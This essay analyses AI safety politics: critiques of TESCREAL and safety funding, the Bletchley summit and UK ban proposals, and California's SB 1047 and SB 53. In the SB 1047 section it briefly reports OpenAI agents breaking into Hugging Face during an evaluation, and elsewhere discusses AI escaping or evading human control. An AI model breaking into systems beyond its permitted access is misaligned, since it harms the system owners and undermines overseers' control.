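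Brennan also objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as if they held them all. Torres has defined a "TESCREAList" in two ways within one article, as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies and as anyone "linked to more than one". A doctor who reads LessWrong, gives a tenth of her pay to malaria charities through an effective altruist group, and finds talk of uploaded minds ridiculous would count only under the looser definition. That definition is enough for a history of the movement, but the charge that its members would sacrifice living people for digital ones depends on the strict one, and probably on more than that, since Torres acknowledges that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views.

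Few people act on the arithmetic either. Brennan says philosophers in these movements mostly treat it as a paradox they want to escape, and that large effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people. Those who have changed careers over AI generally put the odds of extinction within decades far above one in a trillion. If they are right, the danger to the eight billion people now alive is reason enough to worry. Brennan concludes that the real dispute with Torres is over facts.

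Many people who warn of extinction also come from outside these movements. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960, long before the Extropy Institute existed, of a coming "catastrophe" in which machines dominate people. Bengio and Hinton spent decades on neural networks without joining any of the seven movements. Gebru agrees that both were outsiders, but she says Bengio changed after he talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and that Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI. She also suggests that scientists may like to feel important.

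She may be right about how the two men came to their views, but that doesn't help in judging them. Her explanation is also too convenient, because if every outsider who becomes convinced of the danger counts as a convert to the ideology, no outsider's conviction could ever be evidence that people can recognize the danger without accepting the ideology.

### The money

A critic can leave ideology out of the argument and still object to who pays for AI safety work. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how the field recruits people and produces its claims. They examine web forums, career advice, forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, research papers and prize competitions. They begin with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and is persuaded to work on AI risk. The student takes a job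 at a company that builds language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. By then, the community that shaped the student's career is also influencing what journalists and officials think about AI.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that moral convictions and factual claims become hard to separate in such a setting, so outsiders need to understand the community before they can evaluate what it says. This is a reason to check a forecast more carefully when the forecaster, funder and reviewer all belong to one circle, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. Some observers closer to the field share the concern. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building an ecosystem outside universities, researchers shed academia's baggage but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

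In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was also paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of its money comes from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022, and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of them. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries.

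Horizon fellows worked for each of the three senators Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on most for AI legislation. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for companies that build advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to a Georgetown University think tank whose experts testified in Congress about catastrophic risks.

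Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows should not work on subjects where their funder wants particular policies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a licensing system would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. Two of those companies had close ties to Moskovitz. He had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

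The funders denied any conflict. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that it also funded people who did not share its concerns. Moskovitz promised that any profit from Anthropic would go back into philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the program did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But a 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said it did not expect any particular worldview.

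Better evidence of lobbying came from elsewhere in the network. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring. Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed licensing plan to several members of the Omidyar Network, a separate set of policy groups founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He told them he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the plan was not final and that the grants had not affected its recommendations.

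Raji feared that such rules would help the largest companies. Levine claimed the reverse, that rules for the most powerful models burden only the companies rich enough to build them. Each could be right about a different bill. A rule that applies only above a very high level of computing power spares small developers, while a license that everyone needs favors companies with more lawyers. The companies also disagreed about licensing. Altman asked Congress for it, and Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

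Politico later found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and IBM were partly paying for another set of Senate AI fellows, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Some of them went to two of the offices that already had Horizon fellows. Congress employs too few experts, so it relies on fellows paid for by outside funders. Zwetsloot said he hoped Congress would one day no longer need programs like his.

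### Who uses the critique now

The network soon lost its advantage. According to Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, IBM and Meta led a campaign against strict rules, with help from Nvidia, Andreessen's investment firm and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu, who had been "freaked out" by advanced AI the year before, now said he would need to know what specific harm Congress was trying to stop.

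The safety side still has a lot of money. Open Philanthropy has shut the fellowship it used to run under its own name, but AlgorithmWatch, a European group critical of the industry, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on alignment research at $336 million. Some of the newer money comes from the AI company Anthropic, which gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor safety rules, according to the newsletter *The Influence Machine*. This makes it harder for safety advocates to claim that their funding is separate from the industry's.

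Conservatives have taken up the complaint for their own purposes. In the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, names Moskovitz and accuses large AI companies of steering the Biden administration from within. Ben Buchanan, one of the officials involved, replied that he had always worked for American leadership in AI and for safe technology. The newspaper notes that donors often fund people who already agree with them.

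Raji and Cruz can cite the same grants, though she wants Congress to act on bias and privacy and he wants lighter regulation. A left-wing critic who argues only that billionaires pay for AI safety may therefore help defeat rules the left would like. There is less of a risk when the critic identifies the specific rule that the money has distorted.

### Sharing a bill with people one distrusts

Asked what to support instead of a pause, Gebru said companies should have to prove that they are not training on stolen data, and that the law should make it harder for them to exploit workers. If a union got both measures into a bill and a group that depends on Moskovitz's money endorsed it, companies would still have to open their records and treat their workers better, whatever the group's staff believe about digital people. A critic who refused to support the bill because of that endorsement would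 be punishing the workers for having that ally.

The critics and the people they criticize can even agree on halting research. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. *The TESCREAL Bundle* ends with a call for systems built for well-defined purposes, according to Jaiswal (2025). A law that banned superintelligence but allowed software for reading X-rays would fit that demand fairly well, and Yudkowsky could support it too.

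Distrust of AI safety advocates is a reason to vote against a bill when it leaves the important decisions for later. For example, a bill might stop the training of larger models until a board of experts declares it safe to resume. If Gebru and Torres are right, many safety advocates ultimately want AGI and would use their seats on the board to get it. Critics should then ask for seats for workers, or for a rule that only Congress can lift the ban, and withhold their support if the sponsors refuse. Supporters' motives matter less for a requirement to publish training data, because it leaves far less to anyone's discretion.

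Gebru also objects that talk of superintelligence helps companies deceive the public about what their products can do. A joint campaign would probably include a lot of such talk, and no amendment to the bill would change that. But she could stay out of the campaign and still ask legislators to vote for the bill.

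## Britain from the Bletchley Park summit to Labour's choices on AI

In Britain the dispute was more about whom the government listened to than about what safety advocates believe. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Two days before it opened, unions, human rights groups and academics sent him an open letter that called the summit "a missed opportunity".

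### The letter to Sunak

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), whose 48 member unions represent 5.5 million workers, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. More than 100 organizations and individuals signed. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists among the signatories the AFL-CIO, the main European and international union confederations, Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute.

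In the full text, which the TUC published, the signatories call the summit a "closed door event" that had marginalized the workers and communities AI affects most. They say it dwelt on "remote" existential risks from systems whose makers "now seek to shape the rules", while software was already firing people, lenders were profiling applicants by postcode, and police were using discredited tools to predict crime. Amnesty International UK added that Sunak had promoted AI for catching benefit cheats the week before, despite research showing that such systems discriminate.

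Part of the letter makes the distraction argument, which depends on the risk of extinction being remote. The complaint about the guest list would hold even if extinction were likely, because workers would still have a claim to be heard on rules that affect them. But the signatories asked only for an "equal seat at the table", at the summit and afterward, and did not propose a law. That probably made the letter easier for 100 different groups to sign, and it gave Sunak no particular measure to accept or refuse.

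At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also said that bias, privacy and human rights needed attention, so the text included the letter's concerns. The declaration was not binding. Several leading companies also agreed voluntarily to let governments test new models before release. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do the testing, and Bengio took charge of a scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report. The guest list was narrow, but it included the AI Now Institute.

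The harms in the letter were therefore only mentioned, while the government created an institute with a staff and a budget to work on risks from the most capable models. In 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias, as the signatories had feared. Safety advocates did not get binding rules either. Five days after the summit, the Conservative government set out its program of laws in the King's Speech without an AI bill, although the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked for one in August. The committee's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023) noted the omission.

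### The argument about regulatory capture

The letter's remark about who shapes the rules is a short version of an argument about regulatory capture, which means an industry's gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors. Applied to AI safety, the argument runs as follows:

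1. Officials know less about advanced AI than the companies that build it, so they ask the companies what the danger is.
2. The companies describe a danger from future systems of enormous power, not from the products they sell now.
3. That danger seems to call for laboratory tests, security measures and perhaps licenses, which the largest companies already have or can easily afford.
4. Smaller rivals cannot afford them, and workers gain nothing because nobody counted hiring software or surveillance as part of the danger.

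Suppose a license costs £5 million a year in tests and paperwork. A company with billions in revenue would hardly notice, but a firm with 20 employees might give up. Either way, the license would not help a warehouse worker fired by software for packing too slowly.

But the small firm wants an exemption or no license at all, while the warehouse worker needs rules that cover more products. A critic who complains of regulatory capture on behalf of both eventually has to choose between them. The letter's signatories mostly wanted more regulation, but investors and free-market economists use the same argument to ask for less.

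Their favorite version comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who in 1983 described an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because they closed the legal shops. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers profited. This could work even if the two groups never met and the Baptists were sincere.

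Marc Andreessen used the bootleggers-and-Baptists model against safety advocates in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel as the bootleggers. He predicted the bootleggers would win. Andreessen invests in AI startups, so he also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Unions can be bootleggers too, since a rule requiring a trained employee to supervise each system protects their members' jobs.

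Yandle's model explains who supports a law, but not whether the law is a good idea. Alcohol did harm people, even though bootleggers profited from Sunday closing. The model is more useful as a guide to drafting laws. Sunday closing suited the bootleggers because it stopped their competitors from selling while customers went on drinking. An AI law would have the same defect if it kept newcomers out while the largest companies went on training more capable systems.

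### Whether the companies wanted binding rules

If the companies had been warning of catastrophe to get protective laws, they should have supported such laws when legislators proposed them, but their record is mixed. In 2022 OpenAI lobbied European officials not to class general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. Altman's 2023 request that Congress require licensing fits the capture argument much better. But OpenAI then opposed California's 2024 safety bill, and Greg Brockman now helps pay for campaigns against legislators who sponsor such bills.

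Britain has relied on AI companies to cooperate. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes hearings in 2026 at which developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models. The committee found that the companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. The AI Security Institute cannot make a company hand over a model. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic withheld its latest model.

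Anthropic is also the hardest company to classify. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for AI legislation, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* summarizes. He wants risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development. Audits burden small companies more than large ones, which is consistent with the capture argument. A limit on pace could cost Anthropic a lot of revenue or preserve its lead over its rivals, depending on how legislators wrote it.

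This record looks more like a wish to be consulted, combined with resistance to most of the binding rules that legislators drafted, than a plan to win protective laws. The signatories of 2023 were right that Bletchley suited the companies. But they expected the companies to write the rules, and Britain ended up with no rules for the most capable models.

### Labour's promise and the case against copying America

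Labour won the 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Leonard, *King's Speech promises regulation of 'the most powerful AI technologies'*). In its first King's Speech, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" but announced no bill (Harbottle & Lewis, *The King's Speech and the AI Bill*). A witness later told a UK parliamentary committee that ministers had said the planned law would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". Like the Bletchley summit, such a law would have left out the systems people were already using.

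The government did not introduce even the narrow bill. In February 2026 a minister told the Lords that it would legislate "where necessary", according to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that by July a minister asked about AI legislation pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill". Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that month.

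In the spring, a contributor to LabourList, a news site about the party, urged the left to take AI's extreme risks seriously and stop treating the technology as fancy autocomplete or a marketing ploy. *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* praises Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez for taking those risks seriously, but argues that American-style resistance "just doesn't work for a country like the UK", because Britain sells services to the world and depends on investment from American technology companies. If Britain limited AI or shut those companies out, the writer argues, it would lose what little influence it has in Washington and San Francisco. The writer wants Labour instead to spread the economic gains, protect workers from sudden job losses and press companies to reduce their climate footprint.

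This argument is reasonable against a general campaign to keep AI out of Britain but weaker against rules for the most powerful models. A duty to submit those models for testing would affect a handful of companies, and the dispute over Anthropic's model suggests that a friendly attitude does not guarantee access. The writer asks readers to take extreme risks seriously but never explains how redistribution and job protection would reduce them.

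An earlier LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), takes the opposite view. It calls for the AI Security Institute to become a regulator and argues that rules aimed only at the most powerful systems would let specialized AI thrive. Open Rights Group's *Rights vulnerability* (2026) warns of reliance on "foreign private capital" and calls for transparent procurement and respect for human rights when public services adopt AI. Open Rights Group, one of the coordinators of the 2023 letter, treats dependence on American companies as a problem for policy to solve, while LabourList's contributor treats it as a fact that limits policy.

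### The unions and the Greens

In April 2024, after the Bletchley Park summit, the TUC published a draft bill on AI at work. Employers would have to consult workers before using high-risk systems, and people could ask for a human to review a decision about them. The bill would also ban using emotion recognition to workers' disadvantage, but it does not cover superintelligence.

The Green Party of England and Wales promised in its 2024 manifesto to push for a precautionary approach to the harms and risks of AI, and to coordinate with Europe and UNESCO on future ones. It also promised to deal with bias and protect artists' work. The manifesto did not propose a ban on superintelligence, though precaution could justify one, since it means acting before the danger is proved.

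### The parliamentarians who want limits

The push for a ban has come mainly from ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies against superintelligence. Its backers include Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, it had signed up 125 parliamentarians by May 2026, mostly by writing to people it did not know. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, so about 7 percent of MPs had signed. The signatories endorsed binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which falls well short of a ban.

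Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the ban on September 8. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind it, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can overpower or get around the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police. Anyone who tried to develop such a system, or recklessly risked doing so, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The draft also makes it a crime to pursue automated AI research, and requires developers to take precautions against improving a system's ability to hack or manipulate people on its own.

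The largest companies seem unlikely to be the bootleggers here, because they increasingly use AI to build their next models and the draft would make automating that work a crime. The draft could still favor some companies over others, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, while its main American rivals could continue that work in the US. This is one reason Sobel also wants an international agreement.

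More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to back the bill, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Others have supported milder measures. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment from Sobel that would let ministers shut down data centers in an emergency. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* covers a similar proposal in the Lords. Hansard (2026) records a January debate in the Lords on an international moratorium, and Davies's *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (2026) previews a Commons debate on November 19.

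| Parliamentarian | Party | What they backed or proposed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Sobel | Labour | Ban on superintelligence; emergency shutdown powers | Stan; Computer Weekly |
| John McDonnell | Labour | Ban; emergency shutdown powers | Stan; Computer Weekly |
| Dawn Butler | Labour | Emergency shutdown powers | Computer Weekly |
| Lord Hunt | Labour | Asked ministers about an international moratorium | Hansard |
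| Ben Lake | Plaid Cymru | Restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence"; binding rules for the most powerful systems | Davies |
| Lord Clement-Jones | Liberal Democrat | Emergency shutdown powers | TechRadar |
| Zac Goldsmith | Conservative | Ban | Stan |
| George Freeman, Desmond Swayne | Conservative | Emergency shutdown powers | Computer Weekly |

McDonnell, from Labour's left, and Swayne, a Conservative, can both support an off switch even though they disagree about most of economic policy. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel argues for the ban as a matter of national security. That argument may help explain the ban's appeal to former ministers of several parties, but it gives unions less reason to join. In an open letter quoted in Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, another Labour MP, Darren Jones,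 avoids the argument over the industry's motives by saying governments must "step in" whether or not the warnings are genuine.

### A bill for both sets of harms

Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws members from both houses and several parties. On September 14 the committee called for an AI bill that would cover much of what the 2023 signatories and ControlAI each want. Its inquiry concentrated on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The bill would require that people be told when AI significantly affects them, and a single regulator could order remedies without an expensive court case. It would also ban certain uses of profiling and biometric data, and the development of AI powerful enough to evade human control. Developers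 of powerful models would have to submit them to the AI Security Institute.

A TUC official and a safety advocate could both support this, for different reasons. But the committee left the details of the prohibitions to a public consultation, and a government could easily enact the notices and drop the ban, or do the reverse. Not everyone accepts that Britain needs new law. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection, told the committee that the privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

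In November the Commons business committee also called for an AI Safety and Security Bill. The Society for Computers and Law reports that the committee wants a regulator that can pause high-risk training as well as block a release. The power to pause training matters to people who fear losing control of a system before it goes on sale. The committee also wants better protection for whistleblowers and clearer liability, which technology critics could support without believing in superintelligence.

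Burnham has moved toward the safety advocates in his statements but not yet in law, and the government rejected both the ban and the emergency shutdown power. On November 30 he told MPs that AI was nearing a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He proposes an international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which also asks companies to cooperate with the AI Security Institute. He hopes to get the agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. That requires the United States to take part, and President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

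## California's SB 1047 and its mixed supporters

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies that train the largest AI models to guard against disasters. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. It passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the reference entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Elon Musk and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which has nearly 2 million members, both wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

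### Which models and which harms

The final text of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered anyone who adapted such a model using at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations that cost more than $10 million, so a startup that spent $2 million adapting somebody else's model had no duties. Encode Justice, the youth group that had worked with the Future of Life Institute in 2023, pointed out in spring 2024 that no publicly available model was yet large enough for the bill to cover.

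Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

1. Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.
3. Harm on the same scale from an AI model that acts with little human supervision, if a human who did the same would be guilty of a serious crime.
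4. Other threats to public safety of similar severity.

The first two are misuse, and the third is a modest version of loss of control. The words "extinction" and "superintelligence" do not appear, so legislators who thought both were fantasy could still vote for the bill.

Before training began, the developer would have to protect the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol describing its tests. It could not release the model, or put it to use inside the company, if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance each year, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a dangerous incident to the state attorney general.

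The ban on using a risky model exempted training and "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so the ban might well have allowed that test. OpenAI would still have needed a working way to shut the model down, and would have had to report the break-in if it raised the risk of critical harm.

The attorney general could seek a fine only for a violation that injured someone, damaged property, involved theft or posed an imminent threat to the public. The fine could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the first fine could be at most $20 million, though a court could add damages.

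### Why each supporter joined

Three groups sponsored SB 1047, which in California means they formally backed the bill and helped its author. They were the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that campaigns against concentrated economic power. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, quotes their letters. At that stage, most other supporters were safety groups and technology startups, and the Iron Workers were the only union.

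By September, SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA (160,000 members), and the National Organization for Women (NOW, about 500,000 members) had joined the bill's supporters. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) quotes several of the new supporters' letters. ParentsTogether Action (2024), a family advocacy group, also wrote a letter of support.

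| Supporter | Reason it gave | What the final bill offered |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Experts had warned of extinction, and the next models might have dangerous new abilities | Tests, safety protocols and a shutdown |
| Encode Justice | Developers should follow the best practices of leading companies | The same duties for every developer of very large models |
| Economic Security California Action | Amazon, Google and Microsoft control the computing power and the large models | Plans for a public computing cluster |
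| SAG-AFTRA | Members already knew AI's dangers from deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses | Safeguards against disasters, but no rule on either of those |
| NOW | Disasters would fall hardest on vulnerable groups, including women | Safeguards against disasters |
| Fund Her, which helps elect progressive women | Safety rules would come too late after someone built "independent thinking AI" | Safety duties before training and release |
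| ParentsTogether Action | Parents had been left to catch up with social media and wanted to act early this time | Tests, whistleblower protection and public computing |

Economic Security California Action remained a sponsor of the bill even though it got less than it had asked for. The March version would have made cloud companies and developers publish their prices and treat customers alike, which the group thought would help small firms compete. The final bill dropped that rule and kept CalCompute, the public computing cluster, only as a plan that legislators would still have had to fund. The Future of Life Institute worried that private donations would give the large companies influence over the cluster, but the final bill still let the University of California accept them if it hosted CalCompute.

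Unions would have had a say over CalCompute, because the 14 people planning it had to include representatives of affected workers. The nine-member board that would approve the safety rules had a guaranteed seat for the AI industry but none for unions. Whistleblower protection was the safety provision closest to ordinary union business. It would have let employees and contractors report a dangerous model to the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover. Two OpenAI whistleblowers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, supported the bill.

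SAG-AFTRA, NOW and Fund Her wrote to Newsom after the legislature had passed the final text, too late to bargain for changes. The actors' union had less need to bargain because separate bills covered digital copies of performers, and Newsom signed two of them that month. Christian Nunes, NOW's president, told The Verge that she saw SB 1047 as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable.

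Sunstein's theory requires allies to agree only on the rule, but these allies had also accepted some of the safety advocates' reasons. SAG-AFTRA wrote about bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure as well as deepfakes. More than 125 Hollywood figures signed a letter urging Newsom to be "realistic about the risks" (*Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI safety bill*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* describes the effort as the first organized celebrity campaign for AI rules that went beyond the entertainment industry's direct interests.

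In *Governor Newsom Time for AI to progress* (2024), a group of organizations asked Newsom to sign SB 1047 together with AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. Gebru and her co-authors had demanded similar disclosure in their reply to the pause letter. Newsom signed AB 2013.

### The companies and the Democrats who opposed it

Google, Meta and OpenAI each wrote letters against SB 1047. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator led the campaign to kill it. Opponents said it would drive companies out of California, give China the lead in AI and ruin open-source development. The claim about companies leaving was weak, because the bill applied to any company that did business in California, even if its offices were elsewhere. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the threats to leave "just theater". Anthropic had complained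 about earlier versions, but after Wiener amended the bill in response, the company wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

A better objection concerned open-source models, which anyone can download and change. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that nobody would build on a model its maker might have to switch off. The final text partly addressed this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer still controlled. But the developer would also have had to take reasonable care that cheaply adapted copies would not cause critical harm, even though it could not monitor or recall downloaded models. Safety advocates would say this is why developers should test a model before publishing it. If the tests showed that a few thousand dollars of extra training could enable the model to explain how to make pathogens, the company would have had to fix the problem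 or withhold the model. This would have been a real restriction on open-source development, though only for models that cost more than $100 million to train.

Several Democrats in Congress sided with the companies. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. Ro Khanna, a progressive who represents part of Silicon Valley, said he wanted regulation but thought this bill would be ineffective and would punish entrepreneurs and small businesses. Lofgren, Khanna and six other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

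Khanna's point about small businesses is hard to reconcile with the $100 million threshold, unless he meant firms that depend on large open-source models. Lofgren made the distraction argument, but California's legislators were working on dozens of AI bills that year, including several on the harms she listed, so they, at least, could address those harms alongside the risks SB 1047 targeted.

Chamber of Progress, an industry group that calls itself center-left, said SB 1047 forced developers to write "speculative fiction" about machines running amok. Yet it praised CalCompute, the bill's public computing cluster. The cluster was popular even with opponents, but they still did not support the rest of the bill.

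### Where AI ethics researchers stood

The AI Now Institute, Gebru's DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League, three of the best-known organizations that study or oppose harms from AI, appear on neither the list of supporters nor the list of opponents that the California Senate Judiciary Committee compiled for its April hearing, early in the debate. Their absence does not mean they opposed the bill, and groups with small staffs cannot take a position on everything.

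SB 1047 also offered little to advocates concerned about discrimination by AI. A hiring program that rejected thousands of Black applicants would not have caused "critical harm" unless the result was comparable to a mass-casualty attack. A different bill, AB 2930 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required companies to assess such software for its effects and to notify people before using it to make important decisions about them. AB 2930 failed at the end of the session, while SB 1047 reached the governor. This fits the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms, but businesses also strongly opposed AB 2930 and could have defeated it even if Wiener had never written SB 1047.

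Some organizations close to AI ethics researchers did object to the bill. In August, Mozilla, which had signed the British unions' letter about Bletchley, joined Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI in warning Wiener about its effects on open-source developers. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four who answered the pause letter, works at Hugging Face. The three organizations were concerned about who gets to build and inspect AI, so some critics of the largest companies shared an argument with Meta on this bill.

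### Newsom's veto

Newsom agreed in his veto message that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His first objection was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security".

Governor Gavin Newsom was right that the bill could miss dangerous models. A state agency could have changed the bill's computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum training cost would have risen only with inflation. As training became cheaper, a dangerous model might have cost $80 million and fallen outside the bill. That weakness is a reason to cover more models, but the veto left California with no such rules for models of any size.

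Newsom also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of where people used it or whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Judging AI by its use makes sense for discrimination, since the same software can do much more damage when it decides who gets a mortgage than when it recommends films. It works less well for the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent. A model sold for writing recipes could still help someone make a pathogen, and a model could escape before the company had sold it to anyone. Newsom's test fits the worries of AI ethics researchers better than those of safety advocates, though he used it to reject a bill rather than to pass one.

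He also said that regulation should be based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing. He asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise him on new rules.

### What survived in SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. This time he based the bill on the experts' report, worked with Newsom's office and approached the largest companies directly, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). Anthropic endorsed it, and OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

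The new law also depends on computing power, but it requires the most detailed disclosures only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) explains. A revenue test protects startups more directly than a test based on training cost, but a rich laboratory with little revenue could fall below it. According to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures*, the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 injuries or deaths.

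| Matter | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish it, follow it and take reasonable care | Publish it and follow it |
| Model with an unreasonable risk of disaster | No release | No ban |
| Shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
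| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Public computing cluster | Planned, if funded | Planned, if funded |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of computing costs, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept almost intact the parts of SB 1047 that had attracted Economic Security California Action and the unions, but it dropped most of what safety advocates had wanted to let the state stop a dangerous model. The law allows a company to publish a weak safety plan, provided the company follows it. But outsiders can read and criticize the plan, and an employee who knows the company has broken it has some protection for reporting this. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in using their own models internally, which is relevant to the risk of losing control of a model.

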